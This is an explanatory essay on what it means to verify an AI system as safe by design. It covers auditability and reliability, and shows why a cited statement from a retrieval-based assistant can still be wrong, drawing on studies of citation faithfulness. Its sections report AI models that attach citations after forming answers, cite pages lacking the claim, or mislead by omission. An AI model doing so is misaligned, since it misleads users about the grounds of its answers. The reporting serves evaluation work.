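# Can an AI system be verified as safe by design? Auditability, correctness and reliability

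## What "safe by design", "auditable" and "reliable" mean

Developers call an AI system "safe by design" when they believe the way they built it prevents some kind of harm, whatever its record in use so far. A system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and check its past actions, and reliable if it seldom fails at its task. Engineers used these words for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices long before anyone applied them to AI, and much of the careful thinking about what they mean comes from that work.

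An imagined hospital assistant shows how easily these terms are confused. A nurse types a question about a drug's dose, and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write its own) writes the answer. Each sentence ends in a link to a document, usually a page of the hospital's formulary, its list of approved drugs and doses. The maker tells hospitals that the assistant is safe because every sentence links to a document. The assistant, its maker and all figures about them are illustrative.

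A buyer may take that claim to mean that a nurse can check the answer, that the answer is right, and that no patient will come to harm. The links directly help only with checking. A sentence may link to a real page and still get the dose wrong because the model misread the page or the page is out of date. Even when the answer is correct, a patient can be harmed if the nurse then sets the infusion pump to ten times the dose. A wrong answer doesn't always cause harm either, since a pharmacist may catch it before anybody acts on it.

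### Structural claims and their five parts

The word "because" makes the maker's sentence a structural claim, which is a claim that a system's design, not only its observed behaviour, prevents a stated kind of failure. An example is "The assistant cannot display a sentence without a link." An engineer checks this claim by studying the design and trying to defeat it, and a single unlinked sentence refutes it. A behavioural claim concerns how often a system fails when run under stated conditions, such as "The assistant gave the wrong dose in 12 of 2,000 test questions" (the numbers are illustrative). An engineer checks this kind of claim by counting failures, and one more wrong dose only changes the estimate.

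Engineering has an established definition of safety by design, and it is stricter than the maker's. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write technical standards, defines "inherently safe design" as eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing a product's design or operating characteristics. The guide ranks such measures first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow the information. A link at the end of a sentence belongs in the last category, because it protects the patient only if the nurse opens it and reads. A program that withholds unlinked sentences is a guard. An assistant that only displayed the formulary page would come closer to inherently safe design, at least against invented doses, because it would write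 no text of its own.

ISO/IEC also advise writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can and to name the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering". The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, but the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable and assumes that some risk always remains. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly says of software that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) says a developer must first draw the boundary of the system, identify its critical properties and decide how much confidence each one needs. A structural claim must also include its assumptions and an explanation of how the design produces the result. The dosing assistant's maker could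 fill in these five parts as follows.

1. The property, meaning the exact thing that will not happen. No sentence appears on the nurse's screen without a link to an existing page of the formulary.
2. The boundary of the system. The claim covers the language model, the software that searches the formulary and the software that displays the answer. The contents of the formulary, the patient's record, the nurse and the pump lie outside it.
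3. The conditions assumed. The formulary database is online, and nurses reach the assistant only through the hospital's own screen.
4. The mechanism. A separate program looks up every link before display and withholds any sentence whose link is missing or leads nowhere.
5. Whether failure is impossible or only rare. The maker asserts that it is impossible while the conditions hold and the separate program works as written.

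While the database is online and nurses use the hospital's screen, the assistant cannot show a sentence without a link to an existing formulary page, because a separate program withholds any sentence that lacks one. An engineer can check this guarantee, but it is much narrower than what the hospital thought it was buying. It doesn't cover whether the patient is safe or whether the linked page supports the sentence.

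The maker would need a further claim to cover whether the linked page supports the sentence. This would probably be a claim that failure is rare, such as that the page supports all but one sentence in 1,000 (an illustrative figure). Claims that failure is impossible and claims that it is rare are both legitimate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them very rarely, with "rarely" expressed as a number, such as once in a million demands. The problem arises when a maker proves the claim about links, where failure is impossible, and lets buyers assume that the dose is just as certain.

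Jackson's rule for choosing the property is to state it in terms of the world, as far from the software as the system's purpose extends. For a radiotherapy machine, the critical property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose. Computing the beam settings correctly, or sending the right signal to the beam generator, is only a step towards that. He gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to disable it when there were no wheel pulses. The runway was wet, and the aircraft aquaplaned. Because its wheels did not turn, the software disabled reverse thrust even though the aircraft was on the ground, and it overran the runway. Jackson argues that if the requirement had referred to being on the ground, somebody might have questioned whether wheel pulses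 were the same thing. "Has a link" is a proxy for "is the right dose" in much the same way that wheel pulses were a proxy for being on the ground.

A property about what happens to the patient is harder to establish. Verifying that "no patient receives more than the maximum dose" would mean including the patient's record, the nurse and the pump within the system boundary, and the maker controls none of them.

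### Auditable and reliable

Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct from records what a system did and check it against a standard. This requires an audit trail, which is a record of the system's inputs, outputs, actions and versions made while it runs. Reliability is the probability that a system meets its requirements over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions.

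Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, uses car brakes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to explain why the definition includes the conditions. If a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, nobody would say that the brakes failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. Similarly, a wrong answer about a drug outside the formulary counts against the assistant's reliability only if the maker undertook to handle such questions.

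A system can have either quality without the other.

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditable** | Airliner flight control: certifiers examine the design, investigators study every incident, and the safety record is very good | A dosing assistant that links and logs everything and gives a wrong dose in 1 answer in 20 (illustrative) |
| **Opaque** | A dosing assistant with no links and no logs whose doses turn out wrong in 1 answer in 10,000 (illustrative) | Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which contributed to miscarriages of justice and whose failures were hard to demonstrate conclusively |

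The two real cases come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite Horizon to show why designers should sometimes treat logging as a critical function.

Suppose that nurses ask each of the two imagined assistants 400 questions a day. The auditable assistant would give 20 wrong doses a day, and the opaque one would give a wrong dose about every 25 days. For the links to make up this difference, nurses would have to open them during a shift and catch 499 of every 500 wrong answers. But the opaque assistant's low error rate was measured in the past. If an update made it worse, the hospital would find out only from outcomes, and nobody could trace which step had gone wrong. Records of an assistant's steps help people find and repair faults, and so can raise reliability over time, but only if somebody reads them and acts.

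### Reliable and still unsafe

The table has no column for safety, and reliability is not a substitute for it. Leveson writes that one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering is that accidents will not happen if nothing fails, and that this is untrue. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs deployed and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so they programmed the software to shut down the descent engines when it received them. The engines stopped early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them, so making either one more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

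This accident could happen in a hospital that uses the dosing assistant if the formulary gives a dose per kilogram of body weight, the assistant multiplies that dose by the weight in the patient's record, and one ward's record system stores weights in pounds. A 70-kilogram patient's weight appears as 154, the assistant treats that number as kilograms, and the dose it gives is 2.2 times too high. Both the record system and the assistant have worked as specified, and each sentence of the answer links to the correct page, which is accurate.

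Even a system that is reliable as a whole, not just in its parts, can be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that very reliably produces chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant's mission is production, and protecting the neighbours is a constraint on how it carries out that mission. A system can also be safe without being reliable. A fail-safe system may break down often, but it fails into a harmless state. Safety and reliability can even conflict. An assistant that declines to answer whenever the weight looks odd for the patient's age will leave more questions unanswered, but fewer patients will get an overdose.

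Her distinction depends on what the requirements contain. If a specification included every safety constraint, correctly stated, then a system that reliably met it would be safe. In practice, a specification may be incomplete, because people tend to miss constraints that lie outside the boundary they have drawn. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a hazard analysis of a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions, which revealed previously unrecognised hazards in the social setting around the software. They also warn that current AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves, so a developer who attends only to interactions will miss a large part of the danger.

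### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people need. The lander's software would have passed verification, and the mistake was in its specification. The software at Warsaw also met its requirement.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. Verification compares a system with a written text, and a mathematical proof can sometimes settle the comparison. Validation compares the text with hospitals, patients and working habits, which nobody has written down in full. An engineer can verify that the assistant never displays a sentence without a link. Whether links are what keeps patients from overdoses is a matter for validation, and testing the link-checker cannot establish it.

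One verification task on their list is especially difficult for language models. Besides showing that the system does what its specification requires, developers must show that any part which does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. In conventional software, such parts might be a few unused functions in a library. Hardly anything in a language model derives from the requirements for a dosing assistant. The same model can write poems and give confident advice on drugs that the hospital does not stock.

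### Whether "safe" means anything before the failures are named

Verifying a system requires a specification to check it against. In the online post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim gives the example of a metal rod, which a manufacturer rates for a certain load, duration and temperature range. Testers can check whether the rod stays within those limits, and it may pass for one use and fail for another. Manheim writes that we have nothing like such a specification of what language models must do, what they must not do and where people must not use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, covers many known failures but measures them against no agreed standard. He concludes that without a standard, verifying a model's safety is "meaningless", and that a released model is unsafe unless it has a stated use and has passed a standard.

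Several commenters on the post dispute this. One argues that the same car with the same rod is equally safe whether or not a safety standard exists, though relying on the rod without a standard would be foolish. Another points out that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though no standard exists for bears. A third argues that testing without a standard still yields evidence, since a red team's failed attempt to get dangerous behavior out of GPT-4 was some reason to think such behavior was hard to produce. A fourth asks how anyone could judge a standard inadequate if "safe" had no meaning apart from standards.

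In his replies, Manheim grants that a thing may be safe or unsafe whether or not anyone knows it. He narrows his claim to say that nobody can claim a system is safe in a certain way unless they can say what it would mean for the system to be unsafe in that way. He answers the bear and red team examples by saying that people who recognise a danger already have an idea of what failure looks like, which is all he asks for. He also responds to the complaint that industries with standards still have accidents, arguing that this shows standards are insufficient, not unnecessary.

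The objections succeed against the original wording, because informal knowledge of danger is still knowledge, and tests guided by it can change a reasonable person's mind. They do not refute the narrower version, which agrees with Leveson's remark that there can be no failure if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, since any behaviour is then acceptable. Anyone who calls a system safe should say what event would prove the claim wrong.

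How hard it is to list the harms a system must avoid depends on the system. One commenter notes that the informal standard for a building is roughly that it does not collapse, while for a system that handles the whole of language it becomes "all types of harm". Manheim replies that building codes also cover radon and fire exits, and that a harder problem does not justify claiming safety without any model of the risks. The dosing assistant is a fairly easy case, because a hospital pharmacist could list the main failures in an afternoon: a dose above the maximum, a dose meant for another patient, a missed interaction between two drugs. The maker of a general chatbot, which people consult about medicines, contracts and their marriages, faces a much longer list and has no obvious way to know when it is complete.

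## Why a statement traced to a source can still be wrong

The dosing assistant's maker can guarantee that every sentence on the nurse's screen links to an existing page of the formulary. A hospital that concludes from this that every sentence is correct is also assuming several things that the link-checking program doesn't test. For a single answer about a dose, the full argument has the following premises.

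1. Existence. The linked page exists.
2. Support. The page says what the sentence says.
3. Causal use. The assistant relied on the page to write the sentence and did not attach it afterwards.
4. Truth of the source. What the page says is true.
5. Currency and fit. The page is up to date and applies to the patient the nurse asked about.
6. Completeness. The answer leaves out nothing that would change what the nurse should do.

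A sentence is true if the cited page supports it and the page is right, current and applicable. If the page supports the sentence, the page must also exist. Completeness has to be judged for the whole answer, because several true sentences can add up to bad advice if they leave out something important. Whether the assistant used the page doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, so a correct dose is still correct if the assistant reproduced it from its training.

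A sentence can also be true when all of these premises fail. The assistant may guess a dose correctly but link to a page about another drug. The premises give the nurse a reason to believe the sentence, and if the source is wrong or doesn't support the sentence, she loses that reason even if the dose is correct.

Explaining an answer requires finding the sources the assistant relied on, whether or not they are true. An investigator who wants to know why it gave a wrong dose must find the pages it used, including any false ones, since a false page may have caused the error.

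### Support and causal use

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation for such systems. Let *A* be the set of documents the system retrieved, *s* a statement it generated and *a* a document. The pair (*s*, *a*) is a faithful citation if

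- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

A citation is correct, in their sense, if the document supports the statement, whether or not the document influenced it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates both definitions for an AI agent that analyses companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. It defines a citation as correct if *a* belongs to *A* and *a* entails *s* (*a* ⊨ *s*). *a* entails *s* if *s* is true in every situation in which *a* is true.

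A citation is therefore "correct" if the document supports the statement, even if the statement is false. Entailment guarantees that the statement is true if the document is, but neither definition requires the document to be true.

Ordinary documents seldom entail anything so strictly. A formulary page may give an adult dose without stating the assumption that the patient can swallow a tablet. In practice, somebody has to judge whether a source supports a statement, and Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard for this called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). As *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes it, human judges first decide whether they can interpret the output as a standalone proposition. They then ask whether it passes the intuitive test "According to P, s", where P is the source and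 s is the proposition.

A sentence may be impossible to check until a judge turns it into a standalone proposition. For example, a judge cannot assess "The maximum is 40 milligrams a day" (an illustrative figure) without filling in the drug, the patients and the route of administration. The proposition also needs a date, because "the current maximum dose" can be a different claim next year. Worledge and colleagues follow Rashkin's group in treating the time of the question as part of the question.

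Software can judge whether a source supports a statement more cheaply than people can, but it may measure something else. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) distinguish three questions: whether a passage is on the right topic or is where a sentence came from, whether it supports a generated sentence, and whether it entails a short factual claim. They tested eight automatic scorers, and none came close to the best on every dataset of human judgements about support. A hospital that reads "97% of citations verified" (an illustrative figure) should ask what the scorer measured and whether anyone had compared its results with human judgements on drug questions.

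A separate problem is that the source that verifies a statement may not be the one that produced it. Worledge and colleagues call the verifying kind corroborative and the producing kind contributive. They use one formula for both, counting a source as an attribution for a piece of output if a score *v* reaches a chosen cutoff. For corroboration, *v* measures whether the source entails the output. For contribution, *v* is counterfactual and measures, roughly, whether the model would have produced the output without that source. Their contributive sources are mostly training documents, whereas Wallat and colleagues consider documents retrieved for the question, but in both settings a source can be one kind without being the other. A local law can corroborate a legal document even if the model never trained on it, and methods that look for influential training documents sometimes pick out ones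 with no bearing on the content.

A page can also influence a sentence without supporting it, as when a model misreads a dose. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation excludes this case because it requires the page to support the sentence. A link to the misread page would still be very useful to an investigator.

### "The source says X" and "X is true"

If a statement about a dose passes the AIS test, the assistant can introduce it with "According to the formulary". Stating the dose without those words is justified only if the formulary is right.

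In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested GopherCite, a system that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. They used TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions that are easy to answer falsely. When raters saw each answer with its quotation, they judged 59.3% of answers to be both plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotations, alongside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged 22.2% to be truthful and informative. The same answers can therefore score much higher for support than for truth, though a 2022 model's results on deliberately difficult questions are a poor guide to how often current systems go wrong.

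When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen "burn" houses that contain controversial books, with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both pages were accurate, but the answers didn't mention that the claims came from a slogan and the plot of a novel. Menick and colleagues had told the raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, so a rater who applied that instruction strictly would have rejected both. The raters' comments suggest that they saw the claims were not literally true.

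A medical document may also record what a manufacturer recommends, what a trial reported or what an earlier edition advised. An assistant that leaves out that attribution turns a report into advice. The proposal for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without acting in it, is to separate claims from facts in the training data itself.

Menick and colleagues also see a deeper problem in the Red Bull question. A system that must quote a source can quote the slogan to support the false answer, but it has nothing to quote for the true one if no page says that the drink cannot make wings grow. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because somebody had written an article debunking the 10% myth. The dosing assistant could lack a source for the true answer when a nurse asks whether two drugs are safe together. A formulary lists known interactions and rarely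 says that a particular pair has none. A program that withholds sentences not linked to a source would block "No interaction is known" unless some page contained it, yet it would let through a vague warning from a page about a related drug.

### Hard cases

Suppose the hospital also lets the assistant search medical journals. The assistant cites a trial and reports its recommended dose exactly, but the journal has since retracted the paper. The link works, the paper supports the sentence and the assistant used it, so the citation is correct and faithful. The dose may still be wrong, though a retraction only withdraws the evidence for a finding and doesn't prove it false. Limiting the assistant to trusted sources helps, but Menick and colleagues note that even relatively good collections such as Wikipedia contain errors and that no approved list would cover every claim of interest. The approach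 is more workable for a narrow subject, where an approved list such as a formulary can be used, provided that somebody keeps it current.

Conversely, a true statement can have the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the article in place and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, which has nothing to do with the film. A nurse who checked a correct dose against a citation like this would find no support for it and might reject it.

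A model may also attach a citation after it has formed its answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. It may have used the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its training and then looked for a supporting passage. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for evidence afterwards. GopherCite also writes its claim before its quotation, but it has the retrieved page in its input from the start, so the page may have shaped the claim. Menick and colleagues say that their method doesn't try to guarantee that it did.

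Scholars often look up a reference for something they already know, and readers do not feel cheated if the reference supports it. If a reader can fully check a source, knowing that the system used it to produce a statement adds nothing to the case for that statement. But Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law and medicine may be too complex for a simple check, so readers depend on the system having used them properly. Also, an assistant that searches for a page that agrees with its answer may find one even when most pages disagree, and the reader sees only the page that agrees. Such a citation is weaker evidence than it looks, even though it supports the sentence.

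Accurate sentences can also mislead by leaving something out. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a car salesman who says nothing false but does not correct a customer he knows is badly mistaken about a car's condition. In an invented example, the dosing assistant might write, "Adults take 20 milligrams twice a day. The dose can be doubled after a week." Both sentences may be accurate and linked to the right page, but if that page also says to halve the dose in kidney failure, and the nurse's patient has kidney failure, the answer is dangerous. A sentence-by-sentence check would not catch the missing warning. Menick and colleagues similarly warn that a cited study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it.

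An answer with citations may still lack a source for the part that matters. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spent in a coma. It cites sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which the question had already supplied, but not for "three months", the length of the coma. They note that many such low-value citations can heavily skew a score averaged over all citations.

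The last case is a conclusion that follows from two sources but appears in neither. One formulary page might say that drug A blocks a certain liver enzyme, and another that this enzyme breaks down drug B. The assistant concludes that a patient on A may need less B. This could be the most valuable sentence in the answer, but it doesn't meet Zhao and colleagues' definition, because neither page entails it alone. To include it, the definition would have to let documents entail a statement jointly. Even then, the nurse would need to see the reasoning as well as the links, because the inference could be wrong even if both pages are correct, for example if A blocks the enzyme too weakly to matter.

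Automatic checks that compare a sentence with one passage at a time can miss support that is spread across several passages. Ding and colleagues found that an entailment scorer was worse than simple word overlap at matching reference answers to the passages behind them, and they suggest this was because the answers combined several passages. Some true claims have no short source. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would require a list of every president's occupations.

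### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the assistant displays 1,000 sentences, all of them linked, and the linked page supports 900. For 95% of the supported sentences the page is also right, current and applicable, so 855 are true and 45 are false. The other 100 sentences have links that do not support them, and half of these happen to be true. All these figures are illustrative. The share of correct sentences is

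0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, or 90.5%.

The rate of support (90%) and the rate of correctness (90.5%) are close only by coincidence. If one in ten of the unsupported sentences were true instead of half, correctness would fall to 86.5% while support stayed at 90%. The calculation does not include causal use or completeness. Correctness would still be 90.5% if the assistant had written every sentence from its training and attached the links afterwards, with the same quality of support and sources, and some of the 905 true sentences may belong to misleading answers.

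A nurse who opened all 1,000 links and rejected every sentence that its page did not support would discard 100 sentences, 50 of them true. Of the 900 she kept, 855 (95%) would be true and 45 would accurately repeat an error in the source. Those 45 are nearly half of the 95 false sentences she started with, and opening the links would have made her more confident in them. To catch them, she would need a second source or some knowledge of her own.

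If each sentence had a 90.5% chance of being true and errors were independent, a four-sentence answer would be entirely true about 67% of the time (0.905⁴ ≈ 0.67). But errors probably cluster, because one outdated page can introduce errors into every sentence drawn from it. At the same error rate per sentence, clustering would mean that more answers had no errors, but some of the others had several.

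### Beliefs that are true by luck

The 50 unsupported sentences that turn out to be true are also a problem. A nurse who believes one of them has a true belief, but many people would hesitate to say she knows the dose. Pritchard, writing about generative AI, explains this by distinguishing a reliable source, which is accurate with high probability, from a "safe" one, which could not easily be wrong. "Safe" here is a technical term from the theory of knowledge and does not refer to harm to patients.

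Pritchard argues that knowledge requires a belief formed in a way that could not easily have produced a false one. He calls the luck that knowledge rules out "veritic luck". His main example is a lottery. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they do not know it, because a slightly different fall of the balls would have made it the winner. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

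He then argues that generative AI is reliable but not safe in this sense. It usually gives accurate answers because it imitates what an expert would say, but it does so without regard to truth and can easily produce falsehoods, including references to sources that do not exist. Trusting it therefore does not give us knowledge, even when the answer is right.

Pritchard also uses a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. This example separates probability from luck less convincingly than the lottery does, because a 1% chance of death is intolerable however the failures arise. Luck matters even to a hospital that cares only how many doses are wrong, and not whether the nurse's belief counts as knowledge. The assistant's unsupported sentences were true half the time on one mix of questions, but nothing about its sources would keep that rate from falling on a ward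 with unusual patients.

How far the argument applies to an assistant with citations depends on which errors its design rules out. The dosing assistant's link-checker prevents references to pages that do not exist, but the assistant can still invent a dose and cite a real page for it. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. A nurse who opens the formulary page and reads the dose herself is relying on the formulary instead of the assistant, much as the ticket-holder relies on the newspaper. Her belief is only as reliable as the formulary, which the hospital has to keep accurate.

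### Finding and disputing an error

Traceability makes this independent check easier. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite show a quotation instead of a link to a whole page, so that readers could check the evidence faster. In their design, software can ensure that the quotation matches the source word for word, and people decide whether it supports the answer.

When a dose looks wrong, a link to the formulary page also helps to locate the error. If the page gives a different dose, the assistant has misreported it, and the nurse can report the error to the assistant's maker. If the page gives the same dose, the complaint should go to the pharmacists who maintain the formulary, and correcting the page may prevent the same mistake in other answers. Without a link, the nurse could say only that the answer seemed wrong, and nobody would know whether to check the assistant or the formulary first.

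If the hospital keeps past answers, it can also use the links to find every answer that cited a retracted paper and warn the staff who received them. This depends on the assistant citing the sources it actually used. If the assistant learned the paper's finding in training and cited a different source for it, the search will miss that answer, and removing the paper from the collection will not stop the assistant from repeating the finding.

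## How often cited answers fail, and at which step

The premises behind a cited answer can fail separately. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took citations from the answers of commercial language models that search the web, and scored the same citations for several kinds of failure. Their dataset, CITETRACE, can be used to measure how often each kind occurs and whether different kinds occur together.

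### How CITETRACE scores a citation

Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose communities where good answers require expertise, companies have an interest in the answers, and people act on what they read, including medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement. In March and April 2026 they put every question to ten models from five providers, with the same short instruction to search and answer. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers were able to download the cited page for 63.2% of them. They then removed computer code and fragments too short to judge, which left 761,495 citations, each with its question, a passage from the answer and the text of the cited page.

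A small language model, GPT-4o mini, classified the questions, passages and pages. Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

- Fidelity is a graded form of support. A passage scores 5 if the page supports it, 4 if it overstates the page, 3 if the page says the opposite, 2 if it takes related material out of context, and 1 if the claim is absent from the page.
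- Suitability depends on who published the page and what it is about. A fixed table, which panels of specialists reviewed, gives a government health agency 5 for medicine and a personal blog 1. A forum scores 1 for medicine but 5 for programming, where developers treat Stack Overflow as an authority.
- Alignment compares the purpose of the page with the purpose of the question. An advertisement scores 1 when the question asks for a fact.

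None of these scores measures truth. A doctor's accurate blog post fails on suitability, and an agency's outdated page passes.

### What the failures consist of

Across all ten models, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment.

GPT-4o mini judged 61.2% of citations fully supported, leaving 38.8% that were not. The 30.6% figure is lower because it excludes passages that overstated the cited page (7.1%) or contradicted it (1.1%). Seo and colleagues exclude them because a reader who opens the page can still find the claim there in some form. A hospital would probably want to include them. Under its instructions, GPT-4o mini can count a passage as an overstatement if the passage adds a specific number to what the page says, and in an answer about dosing that number could be the dose.

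The largest group of failures, 24.5% of all citations, is labelled "fabricated", meaning that the cited page doesn't contain the claim. The claim may still be true, so 24.5% is not the rate of false statements. One model correctly described the architecture of an image-recognition system but linked to a tutorial that didn't contain the details. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page gives estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, which works out to 99.4% surviving. The citation still received the lowest fidelity score, because the page contains neither the percentage nor the comment that GPT-5 added about it.

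Unsuitable sources were more common on subjects where mistakes can do more harm. Among pages about medicine, law and finance, 38.3% failed, compared with 21.1% of pages on other subjects. Part of this difference comes from the scoring table, which has no failing score for shopping and travel, everyday life or social and professional matters. Without those three subjects, the 21.1% rises to about 31%. For example, when a user asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 relied on a fitness app's blog. The passage scored 5 for fidelity because it repeated the blog almost word for word, but 1 for suitability.

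Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations pointed to addresses that the researchers could not reach. The rate was above 14% for both Google models. GPT-5, for example, cited the US National Climate Assessment at a government address that had gone offline months earlier. Unreachable links are the only failures described here that the dosing assistant's link-checker would catch.

### Fidelity against suitability

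The models differed widely, as these figures from Seo and colleagues show.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Responses with at least one failure of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
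| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.8% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and rarely chose an unsuitable source, but it often cited sources for claims they did not contain. Claude Haiku represented its sources much more faithfully, but 31.8% of them were blogs or social media. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between source quality and faithfulness that affects every model.

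The table is weak evidence of a trade-off between fidelity and source suitability. In its first six rows, fidelity failures range from 12% to 34% while suitability failures stay between 30% and 34%, so the more faithful of these models did not have noticeably worse sources. The trade-off appears only when the OpenAI and xAI models are included, which had better sources and worse fidelity. Five providers are too few to show that one causes the other.

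The fidelity scores may also not be comparable between providers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers judged the last two sentences before each citation marker. If the marker belongs only to the second sentence, the first can make the citation fail unfairly. For Anthropic, they took the passage from a data field called "cited_text". The documentation for Anthropic's web search tool describes this field as up to 150 characters of the cited content, which would make it text from the page, not the answer. In that case, GPT-4o mini would have been comparing the page with itself, and Anthropic's low failure rates would mean little. The example about giving blood doesn't settle the question, because the passage is nearly identical to the blog but is 157 characters long and begins slightly differently.

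Seo and colleagues also tested whether the three kinds of failure are independent. If they were, the share of citations failing on all three would be the product of the separate rates:

0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271 ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%.

The observed number was 3,174 citations, also 0.42%. This match is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because it can hide links between pairs of scores. The published shares of citations that fail on exactly one score imply that about 6.6% fail on both fidelity and suitability, where independence predicts 8.3%, and about 2.2% fail on both fidelity and alignment, where it predicts 1.6%. These differences largely cancel out in the share that fail on all three. A trade-off between fidelity and suitability would also produce a shortage of citations that fail on both.

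By the same arithmetic, about 53% of citations fail on at least one score, and about 23% pass on fidelity but fail on another score. A buyer who checked only whether the cited pages support the sentences would miss that 23%.

### Searching and writing

Seo and colleagues compared models from the same provider, which they assumed share a search system, to find out whether the search or the writing causes the failures. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model. Their suitability failure rates were almost the same. This suggests that better writing can improve fidelity but can't make up for poor search results. The two xAI models showed no such benefit from reasoning.

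The provider accounted for 96% of the differences between models' average scores for suitability and 88% for fidelity. But the choice of model explains less than a tenth of the variation in fidelity between individual citations, so knowing the provider is not enough to predict whether a particular citation is sound. The researchers could not see inside the commercial search systems, and they say their data do not isolate the step at fault.

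A smaller experiment did control the two steps. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) built a research agent, a program that searches a collection, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Its model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is small enough to run on a laptop. In each of the 63 tasks, the agent received the title and abstract of a recent research paper as its question, and the correct sources were the papers in that paper's reference list. In one condition the agent searched a collection of 1,062 documents, and in the other Chaganti gave it the correct papers. He also varied how much of each source the model saw.

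He measured faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support, separately from citation recall, the share of the correct papers that the report cites. Their product is what he calls trustworthy coverage:

trustworthy coverage = faithfulness × citation recall.

The table gives averages over the 63 tasks, with coverage calculated for each task before averaging.

| Sources | Characters seen per source | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
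|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct papers supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Correct papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |
| Agent's own search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Agent's own search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |

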